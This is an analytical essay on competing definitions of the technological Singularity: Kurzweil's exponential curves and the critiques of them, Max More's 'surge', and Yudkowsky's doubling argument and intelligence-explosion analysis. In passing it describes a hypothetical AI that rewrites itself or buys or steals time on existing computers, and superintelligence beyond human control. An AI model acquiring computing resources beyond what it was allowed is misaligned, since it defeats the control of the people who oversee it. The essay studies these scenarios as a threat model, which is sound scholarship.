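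The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil acknowledged that the right software was needed too, and he expected researchers to get it by reverse-engineering the brain, with effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts pointed out that he never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

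### Max More's "surge"

Kurzweil had already given the 2045 date in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). In that exchange More, an early advocate of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, separated three ideas that are all called "singularity". The first is a wall, or prediction horizon, beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future. The second, which he associated with Moravec, is a runaway advance by superintelligent AI that leaves humans behind. The third, which More himself expected, is a "surge" into a posthuman era, in which the rate of change "need not remotely approach infinity".

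More also called the surge a phase transition. He kept "Singularity" as the general name because he thought the change would be historically brief and people as they are now would probably find the result largely incomprehensible. When water boils, its density jumps, so a phase transition in physics is a singularity in the sense of lost regularity, although nothing becomes infinite. But More expected technology to transform the human condition "rapidly but not discontinuously", so "surge" fits his view better than "phase transition".

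More cared about the wording because he feared that people would treat a Singularity with a fixed date as salvation that others would bring about for them. He already saw advocates of life extension who apparently neglected exercise and diet because they hoped that medicine would cure ageing first. He thought Vinge's line about throwing away the old rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", came dangerously close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture".

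Kurzweil agreed that his Singularity was at least a surge. He thought a wall implied infinite change, whereas a surge was compatible with exponential growth. He noted, however, that subtle changes to the assumptions turn one into the other, as he had found in correspondence with Moravec in 1999. But a wall doesn't require infinite change. More's wall requires only change too rapid and deep for human minds to picture, and Vinge's requires only minds that people cannot model. Kurzweil's better argument was that someone will always understand what is happening, even if that someone is a superintelligence.

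The two men disagreed more about how quickly society adopts new technology. Max More pointed out that steel mills, electricity and the telephone had all taken decades to spread, and that businesses often fail to reorganise themselves around good software. He expected the slower parts of society to hold back the faster ones. Kurzweil replied that such obstacles are like stones in a stream, which the water flows around, and that people were adopting each new technology faster than the last. The disagreement matters for Kurzweil's definition because rapid growth in computing transforms human life only if people put the computing to use almost as fast as it arrives, and the growth curve alone can't show that they will.

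More and Kurzweil still ended up close on timing. More's best guess was around the middle of the century, and probably no later than 2100. Kurzweil expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges conversing with it by text couldn't tell it from a person. He called this "a singular milestone" but said it was not the Singularity, because it would not immediately alter human identity. He put the Singularity at about 2045, because biotechnology, nanotechnology and the other trends would need until then to mature. Vinge treats the arrival of superhuman intelligence as the Singularity, while Kurzweil places the Singularity about sixteen years after human-level machines.

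### The definition in 2024

*The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) keeps the same date but changes the definition. Kurzweil now describes an event in which people merge with AI by connecting their brains to "virtual neurons in the cloud", gaining millions of times the computing power of their biological brains. The pace of change, which was central to his 2001 and 2005 definitions, is now the cause of the Singularity rather than the Singularity itself. This brings him closer to Vinge, who listed intimate links between people and computers as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence.

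Kurzweil says that "singularity" is a metaphor and that exponential growth does not imply infinity. He chose the word because it captures "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift" with our present intelligence. He expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as the change happens.

Kurzweil's estimate of the gain in intelligence has varied more than his date for it. In a statement quoted in Recurrent Ventures' *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*, he said that by 2045 people would multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, the figure was "many millions fold", and the 2024 book gives a similar figure.

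Kurzweil's own figures for computing growth have also fallen. The 2001 formula implied that the computing power a dollar buys would rise about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. He reports a rise of about 11,200-fold since the 2005 book appeared, and a doubling time of about sixteen months, up from about a year in 2005. He still writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". The growth is still enormous, but he has kept the date at 2045 through these revisions, so the date is not simply an output of the formula.

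Kurzweil does rely on AI that improves itself. In the 2024 book, he expects self-improving AI and mature nanotechnology in the 2030s, and he expects superhuman AI to help engineers build the links between brains and computers. *The Six Epochs* already described machines that redesign themselves in a faster and faster cycle, and Kurzweil wrote there that his formula for continued acceleration predicts exactly this. Good thought machines that design better machines would set off an explosion, whereas Kurzweil thinks they will keep progress on its existing curve after it has become too fast for unaided humans to sustain.

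## The objection that an exponential has no special point, and Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil dates the Singularity to the mid-2040s, but nothing in his growth curve distinguishes those years from others. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he described the Singularity as "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". He says a trend enters this phase soon after the "knee of the curve", when it becomes noticeable. Critics object that an exponential has no vertical phase or knee, and that where these seem to appear depends on how someone draws the graph.

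### The knee moves with the axis

An exponential grows by the same factor over every interval of the same length. A quantity that doubles every year, for example, becomes 1,024 times as large over any ten years. Its curve for the next decade is therefore its curve for this decade with every value multiplied by 1,024. If the vertical axis is rescaled to match, the two graphs are identical, so nobody could tell from the shape which decade they were looking at.

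An ordinary linear chart makes it hard to see that an exponential has no special point. The table follows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year. It gives the height of the line on two charts of the same size, one covering ten years and the other twenty.

| Year | Value | Height on the 10-year chart | Height on the 20-year chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 0.003% |
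| 7 | 128 | 12.5% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | off the chart | 3% |
| 17 | 131,072 | off the chart | 12.5% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | off the chart | 100% |

On the ten-year chart, the line looks flat until about year 7 and then shoots upwards. On the twenty-year chart, it still looks flat at year 7, and the climb seems to start around year 17. The knee also moves if we define it more strictly as the point where the line reaches 45 degrees on a square chart. It then falls at year 7.2 on the first chart and year 16.2 on the second. Either way, it comes a few doublings before the right-hand edge, so on a chart that ends at the present, the knee seems to have only just happened. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal steps multiply the value by equal factors, the line is straight and has no knee.

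Readers were raising this objection on blogs in the month the book came out. The best-known version is *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), an essay by Kevin Kelly on his blog The Technium. He argued that the curve looks nearly vertical at whatever date the chart ends, so people could have said at any time in the past that the Singularity was near. The essay includes charts by Philip Winston, who drew a curve that looks vertical thirty years ahead, then repeatedly extended it by ten years. With each extension, the stretch that had looked vertical came to look flat. Tim Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, also argued that exponentials have no singular points, and credited Lyle Burkhead with saying so earlier.

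Kurzweil understood the mathematics, and he remarks in the same book that a short enough piece of an exponential looks like a straight line. But he also wrote that the rate of paradigm shift and the capacity of information technology were both beginning to reach the knee of the curve. By his figures, the rate of paradigm shift doubles every decade and the power of information technology doubles about every year. If the knee were a property of each curve, it would be quite a coincidence for two such different trends to reach it together. Their shared timing would be expected if the knee is just how the recent end of any exponential chart looks.

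The physicist Theodore Modis made the same objection in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), but he also considered a more charitable definition of the knee, as the moment when growth that is still exponential begins to have a serious impact on society. He called this definition subjective and tried to make it precise with S-curves, which he thinks all natural growth eventually follows. Unlike an exponential, an S-curve has a ceiling to measure against. By the time it reaches about 13% of that ceiling, it differs from the matching exponential by 15%, enough for most people to see. Modis also argued that a process below about a tenth of its ceiling can't matter much to society, just as a seedling below a tenth of a tree's height may still be eaten by a rabbit. From this and three examples (American oil, transistor counts and world population), he concluded that growth after the knee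 is at most 14-fold, too little for a Singularity.

The comparison with seedlings is weak because a technology's effect on society depends on what it can do now, not on whether its eventual ceiling is ten or a million times higher. Modis is right that the knee, on this reading, concerns social impact and is no longer a feature of the exponential.

Even if the objection is entirely correct, it applies to only one of the ideas that people call the Singularity. Tyler quotes a list by Bostrom that separates "verticality", meaning extremely fast technological development, from the creation of superhuman AI and from a limit to prediction. Vinge's argument relied on the last two, so the self-similarity of exponentials doesn't affect it.

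### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

One of Kurzweil's charts, "Countdown to Singularity", seems to avoid the problem because it appears to converge on a date. It plots events from the origin of life to the personal computer on two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis gives the time from each event to the present, and the vertical axis gives the time from that event to the next one. The origin of life is at the top left, two billion years before the next event, and the personal computer is at the bottom right, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The points in between lie close to a straight line.

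In *The Singularity*, a post for the *Washington Monthly*, Kevin Drum (2005) agreed with Kurzweil that truly intelligent machines were coming, but complained that the chart "cheats" by stopping about thirty years earlier. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. That meant the Singularity was already imminent, and he asked what had happened to it.

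The chart stopped early for a legitimate reason. An event's "time to next event" cannot be calculated until the next event has happened, so the World Wide Web could not yet have its own point.

The line runs into the present because of how the axes work. The gap after each event on the chart is roughly half the event's age. For the personal computer, the age is about thirty years and the gap is fourteen. A straight line at 45 degrees means that this ratio stays the same. If one event happened 32 years ago, the next happened 16 years ago, and the ones after that 8, 4, 2 and 1 years ago, then six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many events fit in before the present. An event a month old would have a gap of about two weeks, close to Drum's figure.

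If taken literally, this line describes hyperbolic growth, which has a finite-time singularity that Kurzweil's exponentials don't have. But that singularity falls on whatever date the person drawing the chart chooses as the present, because the horizontal axis measures age back from that date, where age is zero by definition.

Kelly claimed that Benjamin Franklin, drawing the same graph in 1800, would have found the singularity happening in 1800. To test this, suppose that events happened 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 years before 2005, so that the gap between each event and the next is exactly half the event's age in 2005. In 1800, the events would have been 51, 307, 819, 1,843, 3,891 and 7,987 years old. Leaving out the latest event, which had no successor yet, the gaps would have been 83%, 63%, 56%, 53% and 51% of the events' ages. On a chart that spans eight or nine powers of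 ten, the difference between 50% and 83% is only about a fifth of one power of ten, which is hard to see among scattered points. Franklin would therefore have drawn almost the same straight line, with the singularity in 1800.

But Kelly goes too far when he writes that any graph with two logarithmic axes will show a singularity at time zero. Events exactly a hundred million years apart would give a horizontal line, because the gaps between them would not shrink. He also took the straight line as a sign of exponential growth, but an exponential is straight only when the time axis is linear. The chart does show that Kurzweil's list has roughly as many events per tenfold step in age in recent history as in the distant past. A statistical fit can estimate the date of convergence, as later work with hyperbolic curves does, but nobody can read that date off the chart by eye.

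A list with this pattern could come from history or from the way people remember it. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that people and societies may give equal space in memory to stretches of the past that get longer the further back they lie. For example, the period from two to four lifetimes ago might get as much space as the period from four to eight. Important events would then seem to come closer together towards the present in every generation, which he thought might explain why there have always been prophets announcing that the end is near.

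Modis, whose set of 28 milestones Kurzweil reproduced in the book, had the same doubt. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he recalls including it in his 2012 chapter despite the editor's vehement objections. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged among the milestones because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison or people a thousand years from now would agree. Memory seems a less convincing explanation for the oldest part of the chart, where the compilers had to rely on fossils and rocks, although that evidence also gets thinner with age.

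### What Kurzweil conceded and what he kept

Kurzweil answered Drum by email in 2005 and published a reply to Kelly in May 2006. He told both that extending the "Countdown" line is invalid because a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot continue into the future. The chart's only purpose was to show that evolution and technology have accelerated. To forecast, one has to plot the logarithm of a quantity against ordinary calendar time and check that the technology still has room to grow.

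He is right about this, and it answers Drum's objection. But it leaves the chart's title misleading, because an exponential is a straight line on the kind of chart Kurzweil allows, and no date, including 2045, stands out on it.

Kurzweil conceded almost all of Kelly's main objection. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth and continuous, that an exponential looks the same everywhere, and that the Singularity "is not a discrete event". He wrote that infinity was irrelevant because the metaphor refers to a black hole's event horizon. He called seeing past that horizon difficult rather than impossible because the radiation Stephen Hawking predicted may carry some information out of the black hole.

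Kurzweil still claimed that smooth growth becomes explosive "once the curve reaches transformative levels". His example was the Arpanet, the research network that grew into the internet. When it went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, it interested only a few thousand scientists. Ten years later it went from 10 million nodes to 20 million, 40 million and 80 million. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic plot, but the later one had far greater consequences. Kurzweil had already used the example in his book to warn forecasters. In 1985 engineers could add only a few thousand nodes a year worldwide, so sceptics doubted that the network would ever become significant.

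### Where a threshold could come from

Kurzweil's reply is sound as far as it goes, because a smooth cause can have a sudden effect. A river that rises by a centimetre an hour floods the town when it tops the flood wall. The river's rate of rise doesn't change at that moment, and nobody could work out the height of the wall from it.

The same is true of a parable Kurzweil tells in the book. Lily pads double in number every few days, and when they cover less than 1% of a lake, the owner decides it is safe to go on holiday. After seven more doublings, a 128-fold increase, they cover the whole lake and kill his fish. The disaster happens at a definite time because the lake has a limited area. If the lake were twice the size, the disaster would come one doubling, or a few days, later.

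Kurzweil therefore needs to show how the effects of computing depend on its level, which the growth curve doesn't show. Each doubling may add about as much as the one before. Kevin Kenny, commenting on Felten's post for CITP, argued that people mostly notice ratios. A clerk takes perhaps a minute to make a ledger entry and an adding machine cuts this to a couple of seconds, a huge change, while another hundred operations a second on a modern computer would go unnoticed. If the benefits work like this, exponential growth in computing brings only linear progress. If they instead rise in proportion to computing power, they grow exponentially. In both cases every decade looks like the one before, so a date is special only if something new happens at a particular level of computing power.

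The Arpanet example doesn't show such a level. About ten doublings separate 10,000 nodes from 10 million, and it is hard to say which of them changed society. Later doublings had more impact because they brought in more people, but the impact grew gradually.

Another part of Kurzweil's reply offers a better candidate for a special point, the threshold at which a species can understand its own intelligence. Kelly had questioned whether humans are clever enough to start a chain of ever more intelligent machines. He wrote that a chimpanzee is hundreds of times smarter than an ant but can't make a mind smarter than its own. Some minds might be able to build an equal but nothing substantially better, and he thought people merely assume they belong to a more capable type. Kurzweil answered that chimps are just below the threshold, and that a few small genetic changes, which gave humans a larger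 skull and cortex and a more useful thumb, put us above it. As evidence he pointed to existing simulations of parts of the brain, and he expected researchers to work out the principles of its several hundred regions within about twenty years.

The ability to design a better successor could be a real threshold, since a chain of improvement can't start without it. But machines that match human designers would presumably cross it, and Kurzweil expects those in 2029, so his best argument for a threshold supports an earlier date than the 2045 he gives for the Singularity. He also argues that when growth is fast, the exact height of a threshold matters little for the date. That still holds, but only if there is already good reason to expect a threshold.

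Kelly has since accepted that a smooth curve doesn't rule out a sudden change. When he reposted his essay on Substack in 2026, a reader objected that a phase transition is not a matter of speed, because the rules by which a system's parts coordinate can change abruptly while the underlying variable changes smoothly. Kelly agreed, said he had conflated two ideas, and added that a phase transition could come "any day now". His essay had allowed for such transitions but claimed that nobody can perceive one from the inside. As an example, he imagined a caveman at a fire trying to convince the others that they have started to talk.

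### A fixed wall or a receding horizon

A black hole's event horizon is an exact boundary, whereas foresight usually fades gradually. Tyler pointed out that small uncertainties grow with time, at very different speeds for different things. Some events are unpredictable a few seconds ahead and others are predictable over billions of years, so he saw no reason for prediction in general to fail at one point in the future. (Kurzweil also wrote that high density at the horizon makes it hard to see past, but the curvature of spacetime traps the light, and there need not be any dense matter there.)

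Suppose people can foresee the effects of the next ten doublings of computing power, but no further. If computing power doubles every year, they can see ten years ahead in any year, including 2045, so the limit of their foresight recedes as they approach it. In 2001 Kurzweil fitted a double exponential, in which the doubling time itself shrinks. On that curve, people could see a little under 12 years ahead in 2000, less than seven in 2045 and about three in 2100. This loss of foresight is serious but gradual, and nothing special happens in 2045.

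Under hyperbolic growth, by contrast, a forecaster who can see ten doublings ahead 45 years before the date of divergence can see to within about 16 days of it. One year before, the same ten doublings reach to within about nine hours. Every forecaster's foresight ends just short of the same date, however close they are to it. This fixed limit resembles an event horizon much more closely than anything an exponential can produce.

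The metaphor works better for Kurzweil if it describes a traveller's experience. *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, suggests that his Singularity is an event horizon. In its account, the horizon looks like a singularity to a fixed observer outside, but always seems further down to someone falling in. Kelly had similarly called the Singularity a mirage that travels with us. The traveller's perspective fits Kurzweil's view that people who merge with their machines will be able to follow the change, but it gives those people no reason to single out 2045.

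Even if the Singularity is not a discrete event, 2045 can still label a period, much as historians give rough dates for the Industrial Revolution. Tyler thought technology would very likely transform human life irreversibly, as Kurzweil predicts. He added that the right word for this was "growth", and that it had already happened and would probably happen again.

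## Yudkowsky: from literal divergence to the intelligence explosion

Eliezer Yudkowsky's first argument for the Singularity, unlike Kurzweil's curves, gives a date on which a quantity becomes infinite. It appeared in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he put online in November 1996. By the version of 27 May 2001, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he was also defining the Singularity without any infinity, and he later gave up the word itself.

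### The doubling argument

Yudkowsky starts from a loose form of Moore's law, in which computing speed doubles every two years, and asks what happens once AIs do the research. He rewords the law twice, from doubling every two years to doubling every two years of work, and then to doubling every two subjective years of work, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Papworth (2005) copied this central passage into a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

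For human researchers the three versions make the same predictions, because a person lives through one subjective year per calendar year, so the past record of Moore's law can't be used to tell which version is right. Their predictions differ only when the researchers run on the computers they are improving.

Suppose that AIs reach human equivalence at t = 0 and take two years to double the speed of their computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling, which takes another two subjective years of work, takes one calendar year. Later doublings take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After n doublings, speed is 2ⁿ times its original level and 4/2ⁿ years remain, so speed at each doubling is 4/(4 − t) times the original.

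| Doublings so far | Years elapsed, t | Time left until year 4 | Speed, 4/(4 − t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 4 years | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 year | 4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6 months | 8 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3 months | 16 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 34 hours | 1,024 |
| 20 | 3.999996 | 2 minutes | 1,048,576 |

This is hyperbolic growth, and year 4 is a finite-time singularity in the strict mathematical sense. The formula is exact only at the doublings, because these AIs upgrade their computers in steps. If they upgraded continuously, their speed x would follow dx/dt = x², apart from a constant factor, and diverge after about 2.9 years.

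The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that every doubling needs the same amount of subjective research time, however advanced the computers already are. If each doubling needed twice as much research as the last, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, so every doubling would take two years and growth would be exponential. The second is that there is no physical limit to how fast a computer can run or how quickly anyone can build one. This is a strong assumption, because after the twentieth doubling, in the bottom row of the table, the AIs would have one minute to design, manufacture and install the next generation.

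Yudkowsky later considered how far the speed of research depends on the speed of computers. In a blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers had much slower or much faster computers. He guessed that the doubling time would barely change, perhaps from eighteen months to seventeen or nineteen, because as far as he knew computing power wasn't what limited the engineers.

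This is compatible with the 1996 argument, in which the researchers speed up as well as their computers. But if factories and experiments don't speed up along with the AIs, the doubling time eventually stops shrinking and growth doesn't diverge.

Yudkowsky also projected from the trend in computing speed that computers would match the estimated raw processing power of the human brain in 2021. Four more years would have put the infinity in 2025. The projection covers only hardware, though, and the doublings can't start until someone has also written software that does research as well as people do.

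### Other meanings in the same years

Even in 1996, Yudkowsky meant more by "Singularity" than the divergence. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), the mailing-list post announcing the essay, he described it as an attempt to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and as an explanation of why discussing life after the Singularity is futile. He didn't mention doublings, and his description is much closer to Vinge's wall than to a growth curve.

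Two weeks later, in *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he modelled "*a* (not the) Singularity" as a "Perceptual Transcend", a change after which everything a mind could previously understand becomes obvious in retrospect, and everything it could previously invent becomes obvious. A mind one such step beyond ours would take in all human knowledge in a flash, as people now take in a picture. Yudkowsky counted a single step as a Singularity "for all intents and purposes" and doubted that there would be a second. He admitted that he had invented the concept in about thirty seconds. Still, he was willing to call a large but finite change a Singularity.

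By 1998 Yudkowsky treated infinity as only one option among several. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), which grew out of the discussion Hanson organised on Vinge's concept, replaced Moore's law with a feedback loop inside a single AI. The AI's hardware is more or less fixed in the short term, but it can optimise its own code, which makes it more intelligent and so able to optimise further. If each gain leads to a much smaller one, the AI gets stuck. For example, if every gain is half the size of the one before, all the later gains together only equal the first. If the gains sustain themselves, the AI passes what he called the Transcend Point and eventually reaches the Singularity Point, where it is improving its hardware as well.

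He wrote that the reaction then continues for ever, reaches infinity after a finite time, or dies out unimaginably far above human intelligence, "depending on who you ask". He counted any of the three as a Singularity. If the reaction died out sooner, he called it an "Inflexion Point". His own guess was that the AI would stall somewhere below human level, jump suddenly past it, and then halt at a level sufficient for building new technology rapidly, rather than follow a smooth curve. He conceded that it might also stall at exactly the human level, as Max More had suggested, since that is where every known intelligent being has stopped.

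Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, defined the Singularity as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. Creating a mind slightly smarter than any person would satisfy this definition, even if nothing improved afterwards. He last modified that document in April 2001, a month before the final revision of *Staring into the Singularity*, so he was using the two meanings at the same time.

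### Three schools and their conflict

Yudkowsky's best-known treatment of the word, *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), separates three theses that people had conflated. Each has a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, although people expect it to continue at the pace they are used to | Technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new inventions, including AI, fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
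| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which has produced all progress so far, and the future will be different in kind | Predicting a superhuman mind requires being at least as intelligent, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that technology has made smarter can improve the technology that made them so, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent quickly reaches superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

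Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. He didn't explain how the core claims support each other, but the links are fairly easy to see. If technology accelerates, minds smarter than ours are likely to arrive sooner. Their arrival would make the future strange, and if they worked on their own design, technology would accelerate again.

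Yudkowsky illustrates the conflict with a forecaster who extrapolates Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. If such an AI arrives in 2045 and computing power doubles every two years, the forecaster predicts 27 more doublings by 2099, a 134-million-fold increase. The strong event horizon claim implies that nobody can know this, because it would require outguessing minds cleverer than one's own. Under the strong intelligence explosion claim, the forecast is much too slow, because the old doubling time reflects the speed at which human neurons work. Once the designers think at the speed of transistors, the same 27 doublings should take far less than 54 years, if physics allows them at all.

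Kurzweil's estimate of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century is an extrapolation of this kind, because he expects human-level machines in 2029 and extends the same trend to 2100.

The example shows that accelerating change conflicts with each of the other two schools, but it doesn't show that those two conflict with each other. They do, because the claim that a superintelligence will emerge quickly and stop only at physical limits is a prediction about a future that is supposedly absolutely unpredictable. The conflict is mild, since some predictions are possible even when the details are not predictable. For example, a weak chess player can safely predict that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, will win without being able to tell where it will move next.

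The 2007 essay no longer contains a divergence. Yudkowsky wrote that the feedback would run "not necessarily on a smooth exponential pathway" and would produce superintelligence before it hit physical limits. He had dropped the 1996 argument's assumption that there were no physical limits, and he no longer claimed any particular growth law. He also said that Vinge had coined the word "Singularity" and that it originally meant Vinge's event horizon thesis, so by his own account he was defending a different thesis from the one the word first named. (Ulam had used the word in 1958, though not about superhuman minds.)

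Yudkowsky rejected some other definitions because they weren't theses. An old Extropian FAQ defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what made this moment interesting apart from its definition. The definition also fits the mathematics badly, because the steepest point of an S-curve is a regular point, where the curve is smooth and its slope is finite.

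### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI gains by reinvesting its mental work, which the feedback claim leaves open. An AI can use that work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and these let it do more mental work. He called the yield of this process the return on cognitive reinvestment, and whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how large it is.

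Yudkowsky introduced it with a nuclear reactor, while warning that he was not arguing from analogy. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces by causing further fissions. In the first man-made critical reaction, in Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. At first the neutron level rose after each pull and then settled. Once k passed 1, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

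In that pile k was only 1.0006, and growth was slow because a small share of the neutrons emerge with a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, neutron intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took Fermi 28 minutes would have taken less than two seconds. Fermi was safe because he understood neutrons and uranium atoms. Someone who assumed the graph of neutron intensity would continue as before could have caused a disaster. Yudkowsky thinks nobody yet understands cognitive algorithms as well as Fermi understood his pile.

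Growth in the pile was exponential, and so is growth in a bomb while k and the time between generations stay constant. An intelligence explosion in which each improvement triggers, on average, slightly more than one other at regular intervals would also be exponential, with no finite-time singularity, though its doubling time could be very short. The word "explosion" suits this well because real explosions are violent but finite, and they end when the fuel runs out.

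The pile has a mathematical singularity at k = 1, not at a point in time. Below k = 1, if a few stray neutrons keep entering the pile, the neutron level settles at a value proportional to 1/(1 − k), which is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and infinite at k = 1. The number of neutrons still changes smoothly over time as the rod comes out. Kurzweil's growth curve has no such threshold, where the same small change suddenly has very different consequences.

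Yudkowsky described three scenarios for AI, which he presented as points on a spectrum:

- With k below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Performance might grow only with the logarithm of the effort, for instance. An AI that invests a million units of work then gets back about 13.8 units, and reinvesting those raises the return by only 0.00001. Moore's law eventually breaks down, partly because faster chips no longer accomplish much.
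- With k slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". AIs do a growing share of the world's mental work, and economic growth speeds up gradually, perhaps until the economy doubles every month to a year. No single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress.
- With k well above 1 and quick returns, there is an "intelligence explosion". An AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing computers, and gets the benefit without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

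His argument for the third relies partly on human evolution. As far as he could tell, it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so successive increases in intelligence did not require exponentially more effort. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He added that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from agriculture, science or computers in bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. This is a good reason to doubt that the history of economic growth is a reliable guide to AI, but a weaker reason to think that k would be well above 1, because gains that were easy for evolution may not be easy for an engineer.

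Yudkowsky distinguished the intelligence explosion from a general economic or technological speedup, "which is now often termed a 'Singularity'". His example of such a speedup was Hanson's model, in which computers run emulations of human brains, so that an economy can manufacture skilled workers. The economy doubles within months, but no mind in the model is smarter than existing humans, so the model doesn't address whether a smarter mind could invent one smarter still. Conversely, if an intelligence explosion consisted of one AI improving itself within days, economic statistics might show nothing unusual beforehand.

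The paper treats the size of the returns as an open problem and does not derive a growth curve, let alone one that reaches infinity. Researchers still approach the problem in much the same terms. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, weighs the feedback from AIs doing AI research against the diminishing returns once researchers have made the easy improvements.

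### Giving up the word

On his website, Yudkowsky writes that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when he and others founded their research institute, and that it has since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He says the kind he works on has little to do with Moore's law. "So forget the word", he writes, and then describes Good's feedback loop and the breaking of the human upper bound on intelligence. His 1996 argument started from Moore's law, but on the same page he dismisses everything he produced in 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete.

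The institute, originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, and MIRI (2013) gave practical reasons for the change. Singularity University, a separate organisation, had just acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute had agreed as part of the arrangement to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. In the institute's market research, researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". A general name would also still fit if the institute's activities changed, and the new one reflected a shift towards technical research.

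None of these reasons is that the institute had come to think the word inaccurate, though some of its supporters did. In the comments under *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, one person wrote that the word had "pretty much lost its meaning" and another found it pseudoscientific. A third reported that people in the pub who recognised the institute's name would answer, "ah, Kurzweil!" The science journalist John Horgan admitted in his interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

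The title of one of Yudkowsky's older blog posts changed to match. LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper*, a plan for an academic article, lists it as "Optimization and the Singularity". In the book that collects the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, it is a chapter called "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion".

"Singularity" can refer to an event or to the state of the world after it, while an intelligence explosion is a process that might lead there. In 2025 Yudkowsky was mostly arguing about the result of that process. He published a book that year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and discussed it in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which the computer scientist Cal Newport describes in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* According to Newport, the worry is superintelligence, meaning AI so much smarter than people that they cannot hope to control it.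 This danger does not depend on whether the growth leading to it is exponential, hyperbolic or jerky.

Other people still use the word "singularity", and its meaning has not become any clearer. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had to test the claim that it had arrived against several definitions, including growth that accelerates beyond human control and Kurzweil's merger of people with AI.

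### Is the division fair to Vinge and Kurzweil?

LessWrong adopted the three schools in its reference entry on the Singularity. They work well for classifying claims but less well for classifying people.

Vinge made the strong event horizon claim in 1995, so Yudkowsky wasn't caricaturing him when he attributed it to him in 2007. But Vinge had retreated to a milder claim by 1998. He had also rejected the word "horizon", which suits Kurzweil better.

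The bigger problem is that Vinge also believed in the intelligence explosion. His 1993 essay relies on the same feedback, and in it he wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway". In September 1998, in the posts of Finney and colleagues, he ranked the possible outcomes, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a "very hard takeoff" first, meaning a transition to superhuman intelligence that takes hours or days. He put no Singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Vinge thought the change would happen through the runaway, and that unpredictability would be a consequence. He could hold both views without much strain because he made predictions about the approach to the Singularity, not about the world after it.

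The strong claim of accelerating change describes Kurzweil accurately, since he forecasts dates from smooth curves. But his theory also includes the feedback that Yudkowsky emphasises, because knowledge and computing build on each other in the equations of the *Singularity is Near Appendix*.

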